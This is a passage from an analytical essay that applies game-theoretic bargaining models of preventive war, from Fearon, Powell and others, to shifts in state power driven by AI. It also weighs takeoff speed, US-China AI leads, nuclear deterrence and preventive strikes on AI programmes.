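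In the example where A and B could not agree, suppose these worries lower A's estimate of its own chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.60, and B's estimate of its own from 0.60 to 0.55. The disagreement shrinks from 0.30 to 0.15, which is less than the cost of war, so the two can settle between 0.50 and 0.60. The effect depends on both sides having doubts. Fearon warns that if only one state could clear intruders from its own networks while disabling its enemy's command systems, its conventional forces could become much more effective, at least for a while. He does not know whether that is realistic.

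### Ambiguity or speed

If uncertainty about AI causes miscalculation, it might be safer to get through the uncertain period quickly. Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when states know that powerful AI is coming but cannot judge how advanced their rivals are or how those rivals would react to pressure. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks faster progress could be stabilising if rivals could observe it, and that AGI might later help by giving them shared simulations of a crisis.

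Brundage thinks the speed of AI-driven change is itself dangerous. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to communicate, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might attack on incomplete information. Brundage also fears that competition will lead developers to neglect safety, and that automated weapons could escalate a clash before anyone had time to intervene.

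They disagree partly because they make different assumptions. Kreps assumes that governments can see some signs of each other's progress, such as test results and computing power in use, and she admits that a state hoping for an advantage may prefer secrecy. She also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Rendall and colleagues say many now expect it within a decade. The ambiguous period may therefore be short and lack the openness her argument requires. Even with that openness, governments would mostly learn how capable a rival's models were, and they could still disagree about what those models would do in a war.

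Faster progress would give mistaken estimates less time to cause a war, but it would also make good estimates go out of date sooner. Part of Brundage's worry would remain even if estimates were accurate, because a government that correctly expects a rival to become much stronger soon has more reason to be afraid than one that underestimates the change.

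## Commitment problems: how large and fast a power shift must be

Two governments that keep no secrets and agree exactly on how a war would go can still go to war. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), points to wars that are hard to explain by poor information. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength and resolve well, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. If poor information had been the only problem, Britain would have learned how much it had to concede, and conceding that much would have been better for it than war. But a few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler.

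### Why a promise of restraint is worth so little

The rising state, A, cannot commit itself to today's terms, and the declining state, B, knows that A will want better ones once it is stronger. Even if A is sincere, B can count on getting later only what its reduced strength will secure. To avoid war, A must concede enough now to make up the difference between that and what B could expect from fighting today. If A cannot concede enough, B does better to attack while its odds are still good.

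Fearon notes that B also has a commitment problem. If B could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, A would gain nothing from its new strength, and B would have no reason to attack now. But A knows that B will prefer to concede when the time comes.

B attacks only if it shares A's view that A is about to become stronger, so agreement about relative strength, which Blainey thought kept the peace, is part of the problem here. Good intentions do not solve the problem either. Before 1914 Russia might have liked to promise that it would never press its interests in the Balkans so hard that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with a bolder Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into one whether or not it wanted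 to destroy Austria-Hungary.

### When the rising state makes the offers

In Fearon's model the two states divide a stake every year. A, the rising state, demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. Whoever wins a war takes the whole stake in that year and every later one. Let this year's stake be worth 1 and all later years' stakes together be worth V, discounted to the present. A would win a war now with probability p. Next year B's chance of winning will fall by f and then stay at that level.

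Leaving aside the costs of war for the moment, B can expect this from fighting now:

(1 − p)(1 + V)

The most that A can do to prevent an attack is to give B the whole of this year's stake. From next year A will leave B only what B could then get by fighting, so peace is worth at most

1 + (1 − p − f)V

B fights if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

f × V > p

B therefore attacks when the fall in its chance of winning, times the value of everything after this year, exceeds A's present chance of winning (p), times the value of this year's stake. The most A can give up this year is the whole stake. B could already expect to win 1 − p of it by fighting, so receiving all of it improves B's position by only p of the stake.

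Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.6 and A's is 0.4, and the future is worth 10 times as much as this year. A fall of more than 0.04 in B's chance in a single year brings war. The limit is so low because B would suffer the loss in every later year, while A can compensate B from only one year's share.

If B's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 within a year, fighting now is worth 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 to B. Even if A gives B this year's entire stake, peace is worth only 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4. A would have to give B 3.6 times that stake to make peace worth as much as fighting.

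If the same fall is spread over ten years, B's strength declines by 0.03 a year, and A can give B enough to prevent war. In the first year A gives B 0.90 of the stake, which is 0.60 for B's current strength plus 0.30 to compensate for the coming year's decline. B's share falls to 0.87 in the second year and 0.63 by the tenth. After that B's decline is over and it gets 0.30 a year. These shares are worth 6.6 in total, exactly what B could expect from war, and A can provide them all because none exceeds the whole stake.

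Fearon's own formula includes the cost of war. He writes p₁ and p₂ for A's chance of winning now and later, δ for the value today of a benefit worth 1 next year, and c for B's cost of fighting. War follows if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Dividing both sides by 1 − δ turns this into the condition above with one extra term:

f × V > p + c(1 − δ)

The extra term, usually small, is what B saves by delaying the cost of a war for a year. If a war would cost B half of one year's stake, the limit in the example rises only from 0.040 to about 0.045. In Fearon's summary, war comes when B's decline is too large relative to its costs of war. But if states care a great deal about the future, those costs hardly affect his formula, because A's later offers will leave B no better off than fighting at that point would. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen 2021) reaches an equivalent condition in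 a model where, as in Fearon's, the rising state makes the offers.

### When the declining state makes the offers

Powell gives the same story a different bargaining procedure. B, the declining state, now makes the offers, and a war destroys a fraction d of the stake in every year. If the states are very patient, B fights whenever

f × (1 − d) > d

The condition for war no longer depends on A's present chance of winning, and now compares the size of the shift with the two sides' combined cost of war. The condition changes because whoever makes the offers keeps what the two sides save by not fighting. When A makes the offers, B gets no more each year than it could get from war. When B makes them, A gets only its own value for war and B keeps the savings, so peace is worth more to B and a larger shift is needed to make war attractive.

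Using Powell's measure of cost for both procedures makes them easier to compare. If A makes the offers, war follows when

f × V > p + d / (1 − d)

If B makes them, it follows when

f × V > p + (1 + V) × d / (1 − d)

The destruction counts for only one year in the first condition and for all the years in the second. As V becomes very large, the second reduces to Powell's formula. With A's present chance at 0.4 and the future worth 10, the smallest falls in B's chance that bring war within a year are roughly these:

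| Share of the stake destroyed by war | A makes the offers | B makes the offers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 per cent | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 25 per cent | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 50 per cent | 0.14 | No fall is large enough |

A sudden fall of 0.30 therefore causes war under either procedure if fighting would destroy a tenth of the stake. If fighting would destroy a quarter, the same fall causes war only when A makes the offers.

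Powell's condition is the stronger test of whether any deal is possible. It assumes that A accepts the least it could credibly settle for and B gets everything else. If even this is worse for B than war, no other way of bargaining will produce a deal that B prefers to war. Between the two limits, a peaceful deal exists, but B gets that deal only if B has enough say over later terms. Real governments take turns making proposals, so their limit probably lies between the two. For two nuclear powers, the gap between the limits could be very large, because in Powell's version war could never be worthwhile for B if it destroyed at least half of what they were fighting over.

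### The common mechanism

Powell also states the condition more generally. Each side can secure a certain amount by fighting, and the two amounts add up to less than the total because war is destructive. The difference is the bargaining surplus. War follows when the amount that A can secure rises by more than this surplus from one period to the next.

In the example, the total is 11. If war destroys a tenth of it, A can secure 3.96 by fighting now and B can secure 5.94, which leaves a surplus of 1.10. After B's chance of winning falls by 0.30, A will be able to secure 6.30 in today's terms, an increase of 2.34. This exceeds the surplus, so B fights. If war destroys a quarter of the total, the increase is only 1.95 and the surplus is 2.75, so a deal is possible.

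The condition explains why bargaining breaks down in Fearon's model of preventive war and in one Powell published in 1999. It also covers first-strike advantages, because a state that keeps bargaining gives its opponent the chance to attack first, and that chance amounts to a shift in power.

Bargaining over a source of power can cause the same problem. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. The most advanced AI chips could cause a similar problem, because a state that supplied them to settle one dispute would strengthen its rival for the next.

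But concessions of this kind do not always lead to war. In a later model, Fearon found that if each piece of territory changes the odds of winning only slightly, one state can take the land gradually without ever giving the other a good enough reason to fight. War requires a jump in the odds, such as a state might get by gaining a mountain pass. In Fearon's version, any jump could be enough if the states were patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on how the model treats the cost of war. If war permanently destroys a tenth of the stake, the jump has to be about 11 percentage points to make war certain.

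Powell describes another route to war that requires no shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find that doing so costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of staying ahead forever might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

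### How slow shifts can cause war

Krainin (2015) finds that relatively slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after some delay. Comparing power only from one year to the next can therefore understate the risk of war during a long decline.

Extending the example over several years shows how this can happen. Suppose B makes the offers, war destroys a tenth of the stake, and B's chance of winning falls by 0.10 a year for three years, from 0.6 to 0.3. Each year's fall is well below the one-year limit of 0.16. But fighting now is worth 5.94 to B. If B keeps the peace, the most it can get is the whole stake for three years, worth 2.74 today, plus what A will leave it afterwards, worth 3.06 today. The total is 5.80, so B attacks.

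The one-year comparison fails because it assumes that A will settle next year for what it could win by fighting then. A can do better by waiting until it is stronger still, and B knows it. This matters only if B keeps declining. If the decline stopped after the first year, peace could be worth up to 6.50 to B, and the two could make a deal.

The more governments care about the future, the slower a shift in power can be and still cause war. If the future is worth 10 times as much as this year, A can concede enough to prevent war when B's chance of winning falls by 0.30 over ten years. If the future is worth 100 times as much, fighting now is worth about 54.5 to B, even if war destroys a tenth of the stake. Peace is worth only about 43.4 to B, even if B takes everything for the ten years before it settles for a weaker position. A patient government may therefore be more dangerous here than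 a short-sighted one, although patience usually helps states cooperate.

War may be delayed if the decline is uneven. If B will lose a little strength each year for five years and a great deal in the sixth, A can at first offer enough concessions to keep the peace. B accepts them and attacks just before the large drop. Krainin connects these results to power transition theory, an older account in which wars between great powers result from long-term changes in their relative strength.

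### Statistical tests

Testing the theory is difficult because B acts on how it expects its power to change, but standard data record only how it changed. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, show that a state may attack to prevent a shift that would never have come, or do nothing because it wrongly expects a large shift to be years away. Researchers who compared wars with later changes in power would misread both cases. A successful preventive war also stops the shift that caused it, so the shift never appears in the data.

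Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, use a statistical model to estimate expectations of states' future power, then test whether these forecasts predict who starts disputes. As the theory predicts, states are more likely to become targets when they are forecast to have a better chance of winning in the future. Using forecasts makes this a fairer test than one based on the power states already have.

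The finding that larger expected shifts bring more attacks is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the formulas. It does not show that there is a limit below which states settle, or where that limit lies. Finding the limit would also require knowing how much the leaders valued the future and what the rising state could have offered. Disputes can end well short of war, and the finding does not show that expected shifts are enough to cause a war without secrets or misjudgement. Jack Levy, a political scientist whom Fearon cites, argues that they rarely are.

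### What matters about a new technology

Under this condition, what matters about a new technology is how much it would change the chance of winning a war, which may be quite different from how impressive it is. B also has to consider how likely the change is, since nobody can be sure that a research programme will succeed. Suppose that a breakthrough by A would cut B's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3, that A makes the offers, and that we ignore the costs of war. A can offer B enough to prevent an attack as long as the chance of a breakthrough in the coming year is below about 13 per cent. Above that, B attacks, even if the breakthrough will probably not happen that year.

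Bas and Coe think this helps explain American restraint after 1945. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a note to himself about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, but the United States let the Soviet Union build its own bomb and test it three years later. Bas and Coe find some evidence that the Americans held back partly because they expected the Soviets to take much longer.

Speed matters because A can hand over only a limited amount in each round of bargaining. In the original example, the limit was a fall of 0.04 a year. If the states bargain every month instead, A has only a month's value to give each time, and the limit becomes about 0.003 a month. Bargaining more often therefore doesn't raise the yearly limit. A fall of 0.30 over three months, which a very fast AI takeoff might conceivably bring, would be about 30 times the limit.

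A shift is also more dangerous if it lasts, because B then loses in more of the later years. If B could copy the technology within a year or two, it would gain less from preventing A's lead. But a temporary lead can also be dangerous, because the state that holds it may want to fight before the other catches up. Fearon's model doesn't include this danger, since power moves in only one direction and B fears worse terms but not an attack. Bas and Coe allow either state to acquire the technology first, and fear of that later war can make both readier to fight now. They apply their model to New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, where Maori tribes that had just obtained muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. They argue that the motive was partly preventive, since European ships might soon bring muskets to the other tribes as well.

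The amount A can transfer before the shift may matter as much as the shift itself. The formulas assume that A can pay only out of this year's stake, but Krainin, Ramsay and Wang point out in *War with Sovereign Debt* that it could also borrow. In their illustration, a rising state can count on future gains worth about nine times the current year's stake. When B's chance fell by 0.30 in one year, A needed to transfer 3.6 but had only 1. A could avoid war by borrowing the other 2.6 and repaying the loan from a future share worth 7.0.

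However, lenders have to believe that the shift will happen. Krainin and colleagues find that, for the same expected shift, an unlikely but extreme shift is more dangerous than a likely but moderate one, because a state whose breakthrough fails may be unable to repay its loans. Their example is a nuclear weapons programme. Lenders could be similarly reluctant to lend to a government that hoped for an AI breakthrough.

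A could instead limit its own future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, shows that shifts never cause war between fully informed states that can negotiate over the sources of their power. States have sometimes done this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. Third parties and domestic politics can make states unwilling to accept such deals, for instance if weakening itself to reassure one rival would expose a state to another. Bas and Coe doubt that A could reassure B by handing over territory or other resources before a very powerful technology arrived, because B would still expect to lose power relative to A and would ask for more. The transfers would soon threaten A's survival.

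Liu and Wen suggest the less direct method of making victory less valuable. In their model, the rising state keeps trade barriers that it could remove. A war would leave the winner with a market still limited by the barriers, while peace would allow them to come down later, so the declining state has less reason to fight. They argue that barriers between the United States and China had this effect until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. However, they are mainly describing a trade war, and the method works only if the winner cannot remove the barriers itself.

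## Whether AI would shift power that far and that fast

In the running example, if war would destroy a tenth of the stake, a one-year fall of between 0.05 and 0.16 in B's chance of winning is enough to cause it. Some writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect superintelligence to cause a far larger fall, because the first state to build it could take over the world. Their argument has four premises:

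1. Takeoff is fast, lasting months or a year or two.
2. The leader's advantage lasts long enough to be useful.
3. The leader can quickly turn better AI into military power.
4. Nuclear weapons no longer protect the leader's rivals.

A state could build superintelligence first and still not dominate if its rivals soon caught up, if its new weapons took a decade to produce, or if its rivals could still destroy its cities.

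### How fast takeoff could be

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI research could speed itself up. At Anthropic, AI completed 1 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. If AI could do all of this work with as little computing power as today's models use, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These AI researchers would improve the software, so the same chips could then run more and better ones.

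Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, because ideas then become harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, in the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes between 72 and 89 per cent as long as the one before. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

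This assumes that r stays high and that nothing else holds research back, but a shortage of chips for experiments might. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two reasonable models. In one, extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra researchers are of little use without more chips.

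Time could also be a limit. In the simplest model, the doublings keep getting shorter, so infinitely many fit into a finite period. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such growth is impossible unless the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first cycle takes six months and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a year. If every cycle takes three months, only four fit, however large each improvement is. Training a leading model can take three months or more, although companies can also improve a model after training it. But a state wouldn't need infinite growth to overtake its rivals, and four very large improvements might be enough.

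AI capability is improving quickly, but measurements do not clearly show a takeoff. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step before answering. The steady rise does not rule out a takeoff that begins only when AI does most AI research.

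Forecasts of when that will happen differ by more than a decade. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Brundage, writing in 2025, expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, whereas Kreps allowed 15 to 30 years for full AGI. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, implied a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions, and the survey is now old. For the bargaining problem, the date matters less than how long the change takes once it starts.

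### How long a lead would last

American companies have built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In April, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The same month, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had concluded that the performance gap had largely closed.

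The release of Kimi K3 in July upset American estimates of a six-to-12-month lead over China, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on one independent index, below the best American model at 58 but above three other leading American models at 53, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The three-month gap Raschka measured in December was also for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

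The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models, which include the leading Chinese ones, trail by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so private tests may measure the gap better.

A lead of a few months would represent much more progress during a fast takeoff. If China stayed seven months behind while American progress ran at ten times today's pace, the gap would equal 70 months of progress at the present rate, or nearly six years. A three-month lead would equal two and a half years.

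The gap in capability would shrink again once the leader's progress slowed, because China would reach the same level seven months later. It could catch up sooner by stealing the model or copying published methods. A short lead therefore gives the leader lasting dominance only if it uses the lead before its rival catches up, for example by disarming the rival or stopping its AI programme.

### From better models to military power

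The leader would have to use its advantage within months, but armed forces change slowly. Even brilliantly designed drones would need factories and thousands of decisions, and Fearon adds that the people involved have different goals and information. Greater intelligence can't remove all of these difficulties. By Arrow's theorem, for example, no method of combining people's preferences into a collective choice can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains would go to whichever state used AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, and that its success in doing so would depend more on its government and society than on its models.

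He also guesses that AI would help defenders more than attackers in a land war. Attackers have to cross ground to take it, which exposes them to fire that AI would make more accurate.

AI might speed up production as well as research. More than half of the experts in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But five years is much longer than the leads measured so far. Chan and colleagues add that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much if it had to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators.

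Cyber weapons are the main exception, because they need no factory. Chan and colleagues say a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace. American models also have a clear advantage here. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports British and American government tests in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the leading models gained the most serious kind of control over the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

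The simulated network had no active defenders, but a military network would. AI can also find and repair flaws, so Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace with each other in cyberspace. The leader could do great damage in cyberspace before its factories had changed, but to gain lasting control over another great power, it would also have to deal with that power's nuclear weapons.

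### Why Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to end nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the cities behind it. A nuclear state can destroy the cities without winning any battles. North Korea has 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. America's thousands of extra warheads have not let it force North Korea to give up its own.

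To escape this, the leader in AI would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons stores at almost the same time. Suppose the enemy had 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average two would survive.

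In practice the attacker could not be confident in the 99 per cent figure. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work together the first time, and Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could estimate the odds without real test data. A leader who attacked would have to risk losing several cities based on an estimate that nobody could check.

The target could also make the attack harder by adding decoys, keeping bombers in the air or hiding weapons on the seabed. If AI made submarines detectable in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could station theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A cyberattack on the command system might delay retaliation, but only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon recommends cutting command systems off from outside networks more thoroughly and using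 printed tables of random codes.

He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Nobody could test a national missile shield against a full attack. An enemy could use missiles that change course at random and decoys that confuse the sensors. It could also avoid the shield by smuggling small bombs into the country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, or by releasing underwater drones near ports.

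Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side losing on the battlefield can still raise the bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on how much each side cares as on military strength. The leader in AI could have far better drones and still have to back down if its rival's survival were at stake.

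Fearon expects AI to change the military balance. It could help a state seize territory of limited value, or improve a first strike enough to set off a dangerous arms race. He also admits that some imaginable powers, such as controlling the minds of enemy leaders, would defeat any precaution. But he argues that no useful discussion of policy is possible if one may assume any power that physics allows.

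### How AI could expose nuclear forces

The best argument against Fearon is that AI could threaten the submarines, launchers and command systems on which retaliation depends. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, doubts that submarines hundreds of feet long can stay hidden. AI is good at finding faint signals in noisy data, and satellites and undersea sensors will supply more of it. McGuire thinks the United States can't count on its submarines to be invulnerable even in the next five to ten years, yet it is buying submarines meant to last for decades.

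Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, does not think transparent oceans are close, and expects AI to help submarines hide as well. But he says that even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. He also says autonomous weapons could threaten mobile launchers. A launcher in a forest may move before a missile arrives, but a drone already circling nearby could strike as soon as the order came. On command systems, he reports fears that AI advisers would give hackers new ways to feed false information to a president.

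An attacker might combine these methods. It could disrupt the enemy's communications for an hour, use drones and missiles against the launchers and submarines it had found, and rely on missile defences to stop the few weapons that survived. No single part would have to be perfect, but Fearon's objection about testing still applies because the parts would have to work together on the first attempt.

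The attacker would also need sensors in the oceans and drones near the launchers, and these take time to build and place. McGuire's five to ten years is much longer than a takeoff of months and would give the other side time to respond. The danger would be greater if the sensors and drones were already in place and lacked only the software to make full use of them, because a sudden advance in AI could then expose weapons that had seemed safe a month earlier.

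### Is the sensor problem too hard for any computer?

Finding hidden weapons requires sensor fusion, combining readings from satellites, radar and other instruments and working out which ones come from the same object. Edward Geist makes a stronger claim than Fearon does in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon's summary, Geist argues that results in computer science show AI certainly could not solve the sensor fusion problems involved in a disarming strike, because the information is incomplete and the computation too complex.

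A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be tractable. Two lists of 20 sensor readings can be paired in more than two billion billion ways, but a computer can find the best pairing quickly without trying them all. With three or more lists, matching the readings is NP-hard in general. If P and NP are different, as most experts believe, no method can solve every case exactly in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

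The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger assumption, that solving a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers used it to argue that many other problems were just as hard. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026).

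The refutation means that nobody can now cite the hypothesis to show that sensor fusion must take exponential time, but it does not show that sensor fusion is easy. A method that needed 2^√n steps for a problem of size n would take about 3 billion steps when n is 1,000, which is easy for a computer, but about 10^30 when n is 10,000, which is still infeasible. Translating a tracking problem into 3-SAT can also make the problem much larger and cancel the gain.

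Geist had weak grounds for certainty even before October. P ≠ NP was unproved, and even if true, it rules out only a fast method that is exact in every case. An attacker might do well enough with approximate answers to the cases it met, although the defender could use decoys to make those cases harder. The argument from missing information is stronger. Even if P equalled NP, no algorithm could locate a submarine that had left no trace in the data, or tell a launcher from a decoy that looked identical to every sensor.

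### Three cases

The condition for preventive war shows how much each premise matters. State A leads in AI, and state B is its rival. As before, B's chance of winning starts at 0.6, and the future is worth ten times as much as this year.

In the slow case, A needs 15 years to turn its AI into military strength, and B's chance of winning a war falls by 0.02 a year. In the fast case, all four premises hold and B's chance drops from 0.6 to 0.1 within a year. In the nuclear-capped case, AI advances just as fast, but B's nuclear forces protect nine-tenths of what the two states dispute, so the same drop of 0.50 reduces what B can expect to win by only 0.05 of the total.

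| Case | Fall in a year | Share destroyed by war | Limit if A makes the offers | Limit if B makes the offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.02 | 10 per cent | 0.05 | 0.16 | Deal |
| Fast | 0.50 | 10 per cent | 0.05 | 0.16 | War |
| Nuclear-capped | 0.05 | 50 per cent | 0.14 | No fall is large enough | Deal |

A fast takeoff is not enough to cause war in this model. If factories and armies take 15 years to absorb the new technology, the slow case applies even if superintelligence arrives overnight. The result therefore depends on the premises about military power and nuclear deterrence, which have weaker evidence behind them than the claim that AI research could accelerate.

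The deals in the table are less secure if governments are more patient. If the future is worth 100 times as much as this year, then in the slow case fighting now is worth about 54.5 to B, while peace is worth at most about 46. B therefore attacks no matter which side makes the offers. In the nuclear-capped case a deal still exists, but B may not get it if A dictates the terms.

The fast case may also understate how much B would lose in a war. B has to decide whether to attack while both sides' nuclear forces still work, even if it expects its own to become useless next year. If war now would destroy half of the stake, a deal exists even in the fast case, although B still attacks if A makes all the offers. B would have a stronger motive to attack if it could do so without starting a nuclear war.

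B also can't be sure that the fast case will happen. If A makes the offers and war would destroy a tenth of the stake, B attacks once it sees more than about a 10 per cent chance of the fast case in the coming year. If war would destroy half, the threshold is 28 per cent. The fast case requires all four premises to hold. If B gives each premise the same chance, assuming the ones before it hold, that chance has to be about 57 per cent to reach the lower threshold and about 73 per cent to reach the higher one.

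## Preventive attack on a rival's AI programme

In the slow, fast and nuclear-capped cases, power shifts by itself, and B can only decide whether to fight first. But a military AI programme goes ahead only if a government funds it or at least allows it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts in power come from investments that states choose to make. A state may decide not to invest if it expects that doing so would lead its rival to attack.

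### Programmes that a rival can and cannot see

Suppose A can start a programme that would cut B's chance of winning by 0.30, and the future is worth 10 times as much as this year. The programme would transfer about 3 times this year's stake from B to A. B can stop it by attacking, but would lose 0.6 times this year's stake by doing so. If B can see the programme, it would attack, since that is the smaller loss. A knows this and doesn't start. If the programme were too small to be worth a war, A would go ahead and B would put up with it, so there is no war in either case.

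Secrecy removes this protection. A would be tempted to build in secret if B attacked only when it had proof, but if B always attacked, A would gain nothing by building and B would have no reason to attack. In equilibrium, each side therefore has to be unpredictable. B is willing to attack without proof once the probability that A has a programme reaches 20 per cent (0.6 ÷ 3). A builds just often enough to keep B's suspicion at that level, so four out of five attacks made without proof hit a state with no programme.

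A less effective attack would produce fewer such mistakes. If it worked only half the time, B would need to be 40 per cent sure before attacking, and three in five of its attacks would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro also find, in their own model, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to wage it against a rival that isn't arming.

Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Investigators afterwards found no active nuclear weapons programme, but Iraq had not convinced the United States before the war that it had none. American leaders expected a quick victory, so attacking seemed likely to do them much less harm than an Iraqi bomb might. The theory explains why weak evidence could be enough to prompt an attack. It explains the timing less well, because United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and could have reduced the uncertainty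 further.

B can deter A even with imperfect intelligence. If the programme costs A 2.4 and an attack would cost it another 1, A will not start if B would catch more than 15 per cent of such programmes in time. AI programmes may be harder to deter because companies build AI to make money. If the programme paid for itself, B would have to catch more than 75 per cent to deter A.

### Judging how close a programme is

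Even a state that knows about a rival's programme may not know how far it has got. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe study a state that gets imperfect information over time about a rival's nuclear efforts and progress. War becomes a danger when the state believes the programme is close to success. Attacking earlier would mean fighting a war to stop a programme that might fail anyway.

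In the earlier example of a possible breakthrough, B attacks if it puts the chance of success in the coming year above about 13 per cent. If B believes the chance is 5 per cent, it waits. If a new intelligence report then raises its estimate to 15 per cent, B attacks, whether or not the report is right.

AI makes these estimates difficult. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to follow American progress closely through espionage, but notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They might see every technical advance and still misjudge what it meant. An algorithmic breakthrough could also surprise them. If AI takes over research work as quickly as it did at Anthropic in 2026, even a good estimate could soon be out of date.

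### The nuclear record

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single air raid in June 1981. The raid gave Iraq a reason to make later facilities harder to find. Iraq then built a larger and better hidden enrichment programme, which survived until the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action in 1963. Moscow was not interested, and some American officials doubted that a small Chinese arsenal would change much. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. According to Prebeck's *Preventive Attack*, the United States had shown similar interest in attacking the Soviet programme in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when it was the dominant nuclear power.

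In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed leading scientists, and the United States bombed three of the sites, including the underground plant at Fordow. The attacks did heavy damage but left more doubt about what Iran still had, as international inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Fighting resumed in 2026.

Iraq, Iran and early-1960s China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them today, so each would probably be more reluctant to bomb the other than these past cases suggest.

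### What an attack on AI could destroy

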